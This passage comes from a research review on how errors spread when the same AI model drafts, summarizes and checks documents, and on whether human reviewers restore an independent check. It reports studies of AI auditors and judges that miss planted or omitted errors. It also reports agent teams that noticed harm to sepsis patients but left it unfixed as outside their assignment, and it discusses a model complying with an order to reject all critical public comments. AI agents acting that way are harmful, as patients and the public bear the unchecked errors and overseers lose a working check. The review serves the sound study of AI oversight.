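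Different AI models also missed many of the same figures. In another experiment, models from several developers looked for false numbers in the researcher's notes without seeing the filings. Based on the published counts for four of them, the correlations between their misses (φ) were 0.28 to 0.42. DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 45 (47%) of the 95 figures that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed, compared with 24% of all the figures. Even Qwen3.5, the best of the group, missed 32% of those 95, compared with 13% overall.

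This can happen even if the models share no training, because they all lack the filings. Without the filings, a model can only judge whether a number looks plausible, so a plausible false number can mislead all of them. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen found at least 96% of the altered percentages, many of which were absurd, but only 70% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts.

A program planted the false figures, so the results measure how errors propagate. They don't show what happens when a later stage shares the weakness that produced the error, because the agents had no tendency of their own to make those mistakes. One model also played every role in each version, so there was no mixed pipeline for comparison.

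### Giving later stages the source

In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) varied what the later stages could see. A single model solved 120 arithmetic problems in four stages: extracting the facts, setting up the calculation, computing the result and formatting the answer. Each stage normally saw only the previous stage's output. A program then inserted a bogus step and a wrong value into the first stage's output. The researchers repeated this with four small open-weight models.

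With three of the models, the planted fault cut the pipeline's accuracy to between 23% and 37% of its usual level. When all the later stages could also read the original problem, accuracy stayed at about 70% of that level. The fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved only a fifth of the problems even without a fault, so its accuracy could not fall much further.

With Qwen3-14B, showing the problem to just the next stage gave the full benefit. Replacing the problem's words with blanks removed that benefit, so it came from the content of the problem, not the length of the prompt. Bu and colleagues also added an inspector agent. Accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points higher when the inspector could see the problem than when it couldn't. With the two Qwen models, the inspector changed no answers when it couldn't see the problem.

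A copy of a model can repair an error in an earlier copy's text if it has the source and wouldn't have made the same error itself, but the faulty text can still mislead it. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was 21 points more accurate when an uninformative line replaced the faulty message, although it could see the original problem both times. The Qwen models showed no such effect. An auditor who receives both the evaluation and the briefing might likewise do better to read the evaluation first.

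Splitting the work also lowered accuracy when no fault was planted. Qwen3-14B solved 83% of the problems in one go but only 57% in four strictly separated stages. Some of what looks like compounding error in a pipeline is probably due to information lost in the handoffs.

A later stage may also detect a problem without being able to fix it. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, had one model, GLM-5.2, decide 60 cases based on consumer complaints, audit its decisions and handle the escalated cases. Rahman shortened the evidence, removed parts of it or added contradictions. In every output that followed the required format, the audit stage flagged the damaged evidence, but the escalation stage recovered none of the cases. The escalation stage may not have had the information it needed to recover them. The scores also come from the model's own answers,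 with no human grading.

### Errors that nobody planted

When errors arise naturally, many of them seem to originate in later stages. In *CoCoReviewBench*, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) used a pipeline of AI models to build a dataset from scientific peer reviews. One step sorted the reviewers' comments by topic, and a later one decided who was right when an author disputed a comment. Doctoral students then checked the results for 50 papers.

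The later decision was wrong 47.5% of the time when the sorting was flawed, compared with 31.4% when it was right. But only 11% of the text had a sorting flaw, so those cases accounted for 16% of the wrong decisions. Even if the flaws caused the entire difference, removing them all would lower the overall error rate only from about 33% to 31%.

Errors in the early steps probably didn't cause all of the later ones. The pipeline got every decision right for 48% of the papers and every decision wrong for 18%, and Deng and colleagues infer that some papers were simply harder. A confusing comment can lead to both a sorting error and a wrong decision without the first causing the second, which is Eckhardt and Lee's point about hard cases. The pipeline used different models for different steps, and Deng and colleagues didn't test a version with one model throughout, so the effect of sharing a model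 is unknown here too.

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined how failures cluster within a task. Fifteen models attempted 600 simulated computer tasks in which other agents had left outdated or contradictory reports. For example, one agent might report that a software update had succeeded while a dashboard showed it failing. Each task had several requirements, and the researchers calculated how much more likely than chance a model was to fail a second requirement once it had failed one.

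On easy tasks, this ratio was significantly above 1 for 11 of the 15 models, and above 2 for Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. On hard tasks, it was between 0.99 and 1.06, so the failures were close to independent. Lai and colleagues suggest that short tasks fail because of one early mistake, while long tasks fail because of separate small mistakes.

Part of this pattern may be arithmetic. The ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the failure rate, so a model that fails 90% of the requirements can't score above 1.11, however strongly its failures cluster. How much this matters depends on the definition of a hard task. The paper gives two definitions, one based on the number of steps a task needs and one based on how badly the other models did on it. Under the second, failure rates on hard tasks would be high, so the ratio would have little room to rise.

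Grouping tasks by difficulty also removes much of the correlation that difficulty causes. The ratio over all tasks, which ranged from 1.05 to 1.49, is more relevant to an organization that can't tell in advance which cases will be hard. In any case, the requirements were ways of grading one model's work, not stages that could catch each other's mistakes.

In the same tasks, fixing a problem was harder than finding one. The models passed 28% of the tasks that only required investigating the conflict, but 11% of those that also required resolving it, for instance by reversing a change.

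### Summaries of summaries

Many stages in a real pipeline only condense or rewrite text. They aren't expected to catch errors, but they can introduce them. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims through five such stages. The available evidence neither supported nor contradicted these claims. Each stage had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, but received nothing to verify it with. Five small open-weight models each ran a whole pipeline alone, and then all five ran a shared pipeline in a fixed order. A language program compared the results with the original claims.

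| The summary, compared with the original claim | Same model, after 1 stage | Same model, after 5 stages | Five models, after 1 stage | Five models, after 5 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the meaning | 75% | 63% | 94% | 31% |
| Added information | 10% | 15% | 3% | 29% |
| Contradicted it | 10% | 11% | 2% | 21% |
| Lost part or all of it | 5% | 11% | 1% | 19% |

When one model ran all five stages, the first stage caused most of the loss, as would be expected if the model pulled every text towards one fixed tone. When a different model ran each stage, each could make further changes of its own. The mixed pipeline's largest loss, from 79% to 42%, came at the fourth stage, when Mistral 7B took over.

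The result doesn't show that variety itself distorts the text, because a single bad model could have the same effect. Suppose one of five models garbles half of all claims the first time it processes them, and the other four garble none. Five single-model pipelines would then keep 90% of the claims intact on average, but a pipeline containing all five models would keep only 50%, because every claim has to pass through the bad one. Since Cao and Dou used only one order, they can't separate the effect of the models from the effect of the models' positions in the pipeline.

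Keeping the meaning wasn't really a success either, because the claims had no support and a good pipeline would have flagged them. The single-model pipelines passed most of them on intact, while the mixed pipeline mostly embellished, reversed or garbled them. In another version, each stage also received a record of the claim's source and lack of support. The single-model pipelines then kept the meaning of 97% of the claims and added almost nothing. At each stage, 84% to 94% of the outputs reproduced the record correctly, so a later reader would usually know that the claim lacked support.

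*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that small changes accumulated when models repeatedly processed a text, mainly by translating it. It reports faster distortion in chains with more languages and more models, but that setup increased both together, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

Chains of people have a similar problem. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), people summarized scientific studies, some working from earlier summaries. The summaries distorted the studies' outcomes and conclusions most, and often gave less important details more prominence. If a chain of officials summarized the bus-pass evaluation that way, the last reader might learn which two districts took part but not that the pass helped 2 people in 100.

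### Too little effort or the same blind spot

Later stages may also fail because each agent leaves the problem to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine. In the team, a manager agent divided a programming job among eight coder agents, and all nine ran on the same Claude model as the single agent. The job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set the goals of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both.

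With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 with Opus 4.1, and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second job, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the other four models.

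Srinivasan and colleagues attribute these gaps to *diffusion of responsibility*, which closely resembles the shirking that Sagan described among guards. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gaps, since the single agent had the same weights as the agents in the teams. Another Claude model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. The teams generally did these things less often than the single agent. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points, but it shrank to 4 after a regression controlled for the three behaviors. Trying to fix the harm accounted for nearly two-thirds of that reduction. Apparently the agents often saw the problem but treated it as outside their assignment.

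This analysis has weaknesses. The model that read the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which could have made it more likely to find neglect, although it had to support each judgment with a quotation. On the recommender, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The teams were also choosing between two conflicting goals, which is different from failing to notice that a comparison group is missing.

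The experimenters' changes to the teams are stronger evidence. In one version, the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and let it change any file. The share of sepsis cases caught rose by an average of 26 points, enough to close the gap, though the effect was uneven across models. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points, and this combination was also the most reliable on the recommender. Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems. A ministry whose AI checks fail might therefore blame the shared model when the real problem is that no stage is responsible for making sure the final report is right.

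An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing one thing at a time about the reviewing stage:

| Change | If the reviewer makes too little effort | If the reviewer shares the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Make it solely responsible for the result | It catches more errors | Little changes |
| Use an equally able model without the blind spot, in the same role | Little changes | It catches more errors |
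| Show it the wrong sentence beside the right table and ask whether they agree | It catches the error | It still misses the error |

Suppose a reviewer misses 80% of errors when it is one of several checkers and 30% when it alone is responsible. The 50-point difference then comes from reduced effort. If a different model, also solely responsible, misses 10%, a blind spot that the first reviewer shares with the writer could account for 20 of the remaining 30 points, provided that the two models are equally good at reviewing other writers' work.

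### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied how many stages share a model in a pipeline with at least three stages, a real check, and errors made by the models themselves. Cao and Dou come closest, but their pipelines had no stage that could check anything. This gap already affects practical advice. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) estimates the errors of a hospital pipeline in which three copies of GPT-4 check a discharge summary one after another, but it had to use a figure from studies of other tasks for the correlation between their errors.

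The missing experiment would need several hundred documents like the bus-pass evaluation, and specialists to mark every error in the first drafts. One group of pipelines would use a single model to draft, summarize, report and audit. Others would change the model at one stage at a time, and a last group would use a different model at every stage. The models should be about equally good at each job, and each should be used at each stage equally often, so that one weak model doesn't determine the result.

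In half of the pipelines, the later stages would receive only the previous stage's output, and in the other half they would also receive the original evaluation. If an error goes uncorrected only when the later stages lack the original evaluation, they were copying it. If it also goes uncorrected when they have the evaluation, and more often when the auditor is the same model as the drafter, a shared blind spot is the likely cause. The main result would be the share of the drafter's errors that the auditor misses, reported with the number of false alarms.

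The number of drafts needed depends mostly on how rare the errors are. Experimenters would need about 62 errors for each auditor to distinguish one that misses 90% of errors from one that misses 70%, under the usual statistical standards. If one draft in ten contains an error, that means about 620 drafts for each auditor, or fewer in total if both auditors check the same ones. They would need about 590 errors for each auditor, or about 5,900 drafts, to detect a difference as small as the one in Bhardwaj and colleagues' two-agent tests, 92% versus 87%.

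## Whether people in the pipeline restore an independent check

If a person's errors are independent of a shared model's, it is reasonable to expect that person to catch what the model misses when reading and signing a document. This review is the usual answer to worries about a shared model, and one might expect it to work because people don't have the model's weights.

A person can lose that independence in two ways. One is *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine's output instead of making one's own judgment. The other is seeing only what the model selected, which leaves the person nothing to check it against. In the ministry, an auditor who accepts the 31 because the briefing looks professional shows automation bias. The meeting summary omits that someone asked what the 31 compares with. An official who missed the meeting and signs the summary without the transcript can't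 discover that omission from the summary, even if she is suspicious.

To catch an error, a person must examine the passage, have material that could reveal the error, and recognize it. If a is the chance of the first, v the chance of the second given the first, and r the chance of the third given both, then

P(person misses the error) = 1 − a × v × r.

Suppose an official properly examines 75% of passages, half of the errors in them can be detected from her papers, and she recognizes 80% of those detectable errors. She misses 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 70% of errors. If she were told to examine every passage and did so, she would still miss 60%. If she has no source to check against, many errors can't be detected from her papers, however carefully she reads.

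### Deferring to the model's answer

Automation bias is older than language models. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly diagnosed as showing an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions from a supposed AI. The least experienced were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong.

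Those two figures don't show how accurate the radiologists would have been without any suggestion. A simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals did measure their accuracy without AI advice. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice made them much more accurate than they were alone, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate.

The experiment closest to the bus-pass error is in *Bias in the Loop*, by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025). They showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that participants believed an AI had extracted, and they judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and modeled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with such tables. Unlike the auditor in the ministry,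 the participants all had the source on the screen.

| Error in the suggested figure | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelled number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Real number that broke the definition in the instructions | 31% |

The figure of 31 in the ministry's briefing is an error of the last kind. If the same rate applied here, a non-specialist would miss it about seven times in ten, even with the evaluation open at the right page.

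Deference may not be the main reason. For one table, the suggested figure was correct, but seeing that took some knowledge of how companies account for the electricity they buy. Only 21% of participants got it right. The rest overruled the suggestion, which they would have accepted if they were simply deferring. They apparently didn't understand the table. The experiment can't show how much the AI label added to their errors, because no participants worked without suggestions. Some cases may be hard for both models and non-specialists, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

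Beck and colleagues found some signs of deference. Among participants surveyed about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, those who liked it more accepted more wrong figures. Participants also made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right number for each figure they rejected, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference, but it was only 75 pence. Three wrong suggestions at the start didn't make people noticeably more careful later.

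People sometimes doubt an AI's output and accept it anyway. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a study of 77 people who answered quiz questions, summarized articles and planned trips with a language model that researchers had primed with plausible falsehoods. The people who relied on the model too much often skipped reading the task, pasted in whole paragraphs, and accepted false statements even after hesitating over them. Those who relied on it least made sure they understood the task first. The researchers didn't assign these habits at random, so the habits may only reflect how careful each person already was.

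Evidence also suggests that automation bias is weaker in ordinary professional work than in laboratories. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online participants for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether an offender would reoffend. In all four that found no bias, experts did tasks from their own field. Three other studies of experts on familiar tasks found only weak effects. A ministry's own analysts may therefore do better than Beck and colleagues' participants, though a generalist who has to clear six briefings by evening might not.

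### Errors that leave nothing to check

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, separates two kinds of error in AI-drafted legal documents. A lawyer can look up an invented citation, but nothing in the draft points to a missing precedent. Williams argues that the only way to find such an omission is to redo the work the tool was supposed to save.

The summary of the bus-pass meeting has an omission of this kind. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) observes that a summary can reverse its source's meaning by leaving things out, even when every statement in it comes from the source. Uncertainty absorption, as described by March and Simon, already had this effect in offices without computers, but there the reader could at least ask the author what had been left out.

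The best measurements of such omissions come from medical consultations, where AI tools now listen and draft the clinical note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in such notes in three published audits. They then tested whether AI reviewers with the full transcript could find the omissions. Each reviewer scored a sound note and a copy with one flaw. Across eight designs, the reviewers gave the flawed copy the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

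Using several AI reviewers may not solve this. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions.

Fox and colleagues cite a planted-error study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. If that is typical, a human reviewer could catch omissions that a second model would miss. But *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, concludes from simulation studies that omissions may be particularly hard for people to spot. The same paper reports that human review cut the overall rate of clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who edits a note from their own consultation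 can use their memory of it as a second record.

The check on the ministry's meeting summary would depend heavily on who signs it. The official who asked the awkward question would probably notice that the summary left out her question, at least if she read it that week. The minister has nothing to compare the summary with because he or she wasn't at the meeting.

Human note-takers leave things out too. Fox and colleagues had planned to use clinicians' own notes as an answer key, but models that compared 98 of these notes with the transcripts found at least one material discrepancy in each, with averages of about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other. Missing facts were the most common problem in the first collection. Some notes also turned a doctor's tentative opinion, such as "i think you've got a little contusion", into a definite diagnosis. The standard was strict, since a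 good note can be short and omit some facts. Even so, a ministry that went back to human minute-takers would also lose some awkward questions.

### When the model shapes the reader's own view

Officials also write with AI models, rather than only reading finished text, and the model can then influence the judgment that was supposed to check it.

In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose writing assistant was biased towards one side were twice as likely to argue for that side as people without an assistant. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that view (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*).

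Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues' *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in March 2026) extended this to other subjects in two experiments with 2,582 people. The participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's, and most of them didn't notice its bias. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even in people who didn't accept the suggested text. Warnings about possible bias did little to reduce the shift.

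In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and by analyzing the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions tended to appear before the writers had worked out what they thought, and the writers turned to deciding whether they agreed with the suggestions. Topics that suggestions raised were more likely to be in the finished essay, even after the analysis accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

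The researchers had made these assistants favor one side, and Bhat and colleagues used one based on GPT-3, which is now a very old model. An assistant with no instructions to persuade would presumably shift opinions less. But it can still do harm in the ministry without arguing for or against bus passes. If an official prepares for the meeting with the model that wrote the briefing, and it suggests three questions about funding, she may never ask about the comparison group.

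The same influence can make a group's members more alike. If all six officials prepare with one model, they may arrive with the same questions, and their agreement will look like six independent opinions. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* warns of this false consensus, but it offers an argument, not an experiment with officials. Older evidence comes from data labeling, the task that Beck and colleagues studied. They cite a 2010 finding that people who correct a machine's labels make more systematic errors than people who label from scratch, whose mistakes are more random. They also point out that agreement among people who correct labels overstates the quality of their work, since they all started from the same suggestions.

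### Radiologists and AI in the Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that people and AI can make up for each other's errors comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of almost 106,000 Swedish women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. About 90% of the mammograms in this group went to a single reader.

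Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. False alarms were equally common in both groups. So screening improved when software replaced most of the second human readings, which would be hard to explain if the software and the radiologists missed the same cancers.

The reduction in missed cancers is less certain than those percentages suggest. The trial counted a cancer as missed if it was found between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 missed cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detections at screening rose by much more, from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. If all the additional cancers would otherwise have been found within two years, missed cancers should have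 fallen by about 1.4 per 1,000 instead of 0.2, so most of the additional cancers were probably slower-growing. Finding these early may be valuable, but it is different from catching an error that was about to cause harm.

The trial also doesn't show which of two explanations accounts for the gain. The software may detect cancers that radiologists overlook, or it may only lead them to read the riskiest tenth with more care. Only the first explanation requires the software and the radiologists to tend to miss different cancers.

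*Performance across different versions* measures the overlap more directly. Researchers ran the software on past mammograms and compared the scores with what happened to the women. The version used in the Swedish trial failed to give its top score to 13% of the cancers that radiologists had caught at screening and 55% of those they had missed, which only came to light later. If radiologists miss 26% of cancers, as in the Swedish control group, the correlation between the two sets of misses (φ) is about 0.43, close to the average of 0.39 among Kohli's nine AI judges. Some of this correlation must come from tumors that were not yet visible when the women were screened, which no reader could have caught.

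A second reader can still be useful with a correlation of that size, as the software was in another trial. The radiologists didn't see its results, and any mammogram it scored high enough went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement did better than two radiologists alone. In the same trial, one radiologist plus the software found at least as many cancers as two radiologists.

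Much of this depends on conditions the ministry lacks. The radiologist always has the mammogram itself, which corresponds to the evaluation rather than the briefing, and has years of training in reading it. The software does one narrow task, and within two years the programme learns about many of the cancers it missed. The ministry gets no such feedback on its briefings. The trial shows that a person and a machine can check each other well, but a generalist who signs a summary is in a very different position.

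### Have AI errors reached human forecasters?

If people absorb the errors of the models they consult, those errors should eventually appear in human judgments. Theodor Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for them using questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The first of its three studies found the high correlation, described earlier, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The other two tested whether human forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts.

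The second study used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Spiro compared the community's forecast just before November with its first forecast after February 1, 2023. The forecast had moved slightly towards those the models would have produced (a correlation of 0.20). But the models were often right, so people may have moved that way because they were learning the truth from other sources. After controlling for the eventual outcome, the community moved about 0.2 percentage points for every 10 points that separated it from the models, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

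This is weak evidence that nothing happened. By Spiro's calculation, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The "after" forecast also came about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people can have been using it for forecasting, and the three models in the study didn't exist yet. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually accurate. Their average squared error was 0.084, roughly half that of the best model, so they had little reason to defer to a model.

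The third study compared people's and models' patterns of bias across five subjects, such as technology and health. Before ChatGPT's release, people overestimated the likelihood of events in much the same subjects as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards the correlation fell to −0.28, whereas one would expect it to rise if people were copying the models. The change was not statistically significant, which was very unlikely with only five subjects. The earlier correlation also depends heavily on technology, which had only 16 questions in that period. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.55.

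Spiro suggests that the models inherited the biases from human writing. If so, people and models can make the same errors even if they never interact, because both learned from the same newspapers and reports. An official who has read a hundred press releases about programs that "helped" some percentage of participants into work may find nothing odd in the briefing's sentence, and a model trained on those releases may not flag it.

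### Source, time, expertise and a view formed first

A reviewer without access to the source may have no way to find an error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows this with an AI reviewer, which makes it easy to control what the reviewer sees. The reviewer checked drafts against company accounts but could look up only a limited number of lines. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and 100% with nine, which was enough to check every line. The experiment didn't involve people, but a person who has only the briefing, or who never opens the archived transcript, is in the same position as the reviewer with no lookups.

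Time limits how much of the source a person can check. If a briefing contains 30 figures and each takes two minutes to trace, an official with 20 minutes can check only ten. More time would let them check more figures, but wouldn't ensure that they recognize the errors. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the people who spent longest accepted fewer wrong figures, after the analysis adjusted for other differences between participants, but they also rejected more correct ones.

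To restore an independent check, people in the pipeline need expertise in whatever the model tends to get wrong. An experienced civil servant who knows how ministers think and how bills pass may still not ask for a comparison group, so seniority is a poor substitute for training in program evaluation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists more often agreed with wrong AI advice, and that people deferred more when the advice was hard to verify.

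Forming a view first protects the reviewer from the model's framing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to decide before seeing it. Explanations from the AI helped when checking its answer was easier than solving the problem alone, but in other studies they increased overreliance. Helming and Marsh's guidelines in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* apply the practice of forming a view first to a ministerial briefing. Before opening the chatbot, an official lists the groups affected and the likely trade-offs and sends the list to a manager, who can later see which ideas came from the official and which from the chatbot.

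In the bus-pass case, an official could read the evaluation and write down what the pass achieved before reading the briefing. If she wrote "about 2 in 100", she would notice that the briefing's 31 was different. But if she misread the table as the model did, she would also write 31 and see no discrepancy.

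## Organizations that use AI at several stages, and errors that got through

Government agencies now use AI to draft rules, write reports and review inspection evidence, but they seldom publish which model they used at which stage. That makes it hard to find a real counterpart to the bus-pass pipeline. In some cases an organization could have used one tool at several stages, but nobody has shown that it did. In others an error got past several checks, but the organization may have used AI for only one of them.

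### One tool for a whole rulemaking

To make or repeal a regulation, a US federal agency must usually publish a proposal, invite public comments, and publish a final rule that responds to the significant ones. Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*, explains why this should improve the rule. Commenters may disagree with the agency, so their objections test the proposal. Answering in writing is a second test, because people often notice gaps in their understanding only when they try to explain something. A court can also strike down a rule if the agency fails to respond to the comments, as Ascher (2026) notes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*.

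Public comment is probably one of the more independent checks an agency has, since commenters don't answer to its managers and often have information of their own. But an objection has an effect only if someone at the agency reads and understands it. In the bus-pass example, the model's summary of a six-person meeting left out one official's question. A summary of several thousand comments could omit an objection far more easily.

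A tool called SweetREX would have put AI on both sides of this check. Christopher Sweet created it while working with the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which has since disbanded. Skerry describes the tool in *Trump’s AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, written for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes unfettered use of AI in rulemaking. The tool could identify regulations to eliminate, draft the proposal, analyze hundreds of thousands of comments and draft the final rule. Each agency would decide how much human oversight to require. If the model mistook one regulation for a duplicate of another when drafting the proposal, it might repeat the mistake when deciding whether a comment about the difference was significant.

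There is no public evidence that an agency ever put a rule through all these steps. SweetREX was still in development in August 2025, when officials first discussed it on an Office of Management and Budget video call. DOGE pitched it to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and planned to offer it to other agencies. Skerry writes that it is unclear whether DOGE used the tool, and that HUD has not commented. Aida's essay follows a hypothetical HUD rule from an AI-drafted proposal to an AI-drafted final notice.

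According to Ascher, some agencies are developing tools that categorize public comments, and the Treasury has reported one that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents. Neither example shows an agency using the same model to write a proposal and then judge the objections to it.

Aida thinks a rule made this way could look responsive, with detailed replies to more comments than usual, even if nobody at the agency had read the best comments in full. A manager could also tell the model to "rebut and reject all critical comments." An employee told to do this might develop doubts while writing, but a model would be more likely to comply. The common cause would then be the instruction, so a model from another developer might well reject the same comments. Aida acknowledges that human officials also get attached to their proposals. Still, courts have a test for how far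 a final rule may depart from the proposal, which suggests that agencies sometimes change their minds. Aida does not measure how often people or models dismiss a good objection.

Measuring that would be laborious. Ascher points out that validating an AI summary of a large set of comments may mean reviewing the comments again. Ascher also suggests asking a model the same question more than once and being more confident if the answers agree. But the answers will also agree if the model misreads a comment the same way each time.

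In January 2026 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reported that the Transportation Department planned to draft regulations with its version of Google's Gemini. The report drew on internal records and interviews with six staff members. At a demonstration in December, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues "We want good enough," according to meeting notes. He wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft.

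In the demonstration, Gemini produced something that resembled a proposed rule but, as one employee recalled, seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. Another employee came away thinking that the staff's future job would be to proofread. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the start of President Trump's second term, including more than 100 attorneys, so fewer experts would have been available to check a larger number of drafts.

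One staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule. The rule was still unpublished, so outsiders couldn't see the draft or how anyone had reviewed it. ProPublica's report doesn't mention any plan to analyze comments with Gemini. But Justin Ubert, a technology official at the department's transit agency, predicted that people would eventually only oversee "AI-to-AI interactions."

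### Reports to Congress

Congress requires the Defense Department to report regularly on its programs, partly so that legislators can oversee them. The number of required reports grew from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026). The department now writes some of these reports with AI. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that he could load all the papers into an AI tool and produce in five hours a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time.

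Another official, Jacob Glassman, asked a short-staffed team to write a report with GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. About a week later, the team told him it was the best report they had written in five years. They were judging their own work, and outsiders can't compare the report with earlier ones because Glassman didn't identify it. In Michael's example, people presumably spent some of the 195 hours reading the papers, and might have noticed then that two of them disagreed.

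Congressional staff may read these reports with similar tools. By August 2026 both chambers had approved Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House had also approved Claude, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Staff used AI to prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. The Senate's approval memo, published in 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, lists summarizing information and preparing briefing material among Copilot's uses.

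GenAI.mil launched in December 2025 with a version of Gemini, so the writers and readers of a Pentagon report can both use that model family. Suppose Gemini misreads a table of program costs while drafting a report. If a committee aide then asks Gemini to summarize the report and suggest questions, it might not suggest any about the costs. Claude could easily miss the error too, because the aide has only the report and the source papers are still at the Pentagon. The committee can demand the papers or call witnesses, but it needs a reason to do so.

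No public account traces a particular report from an AI model at the Pentagon to one in Congress, and the use of AI in Congress is probably uneven. Wilson (2026), who trains congressional staff, testified in March that staff were unsure what the rules permitted. The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* reports that it was unclear how committee aides who handle classified information should use the tools. This matters here because some defense reports are classified.

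### Inspectors and clinicians with the same tool

The best-documented overlap is at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), reports that some VA staff have used AI chat tools for patients' notes and that the OIG, which inspects the VA's healthcare, uses one of the same tools.

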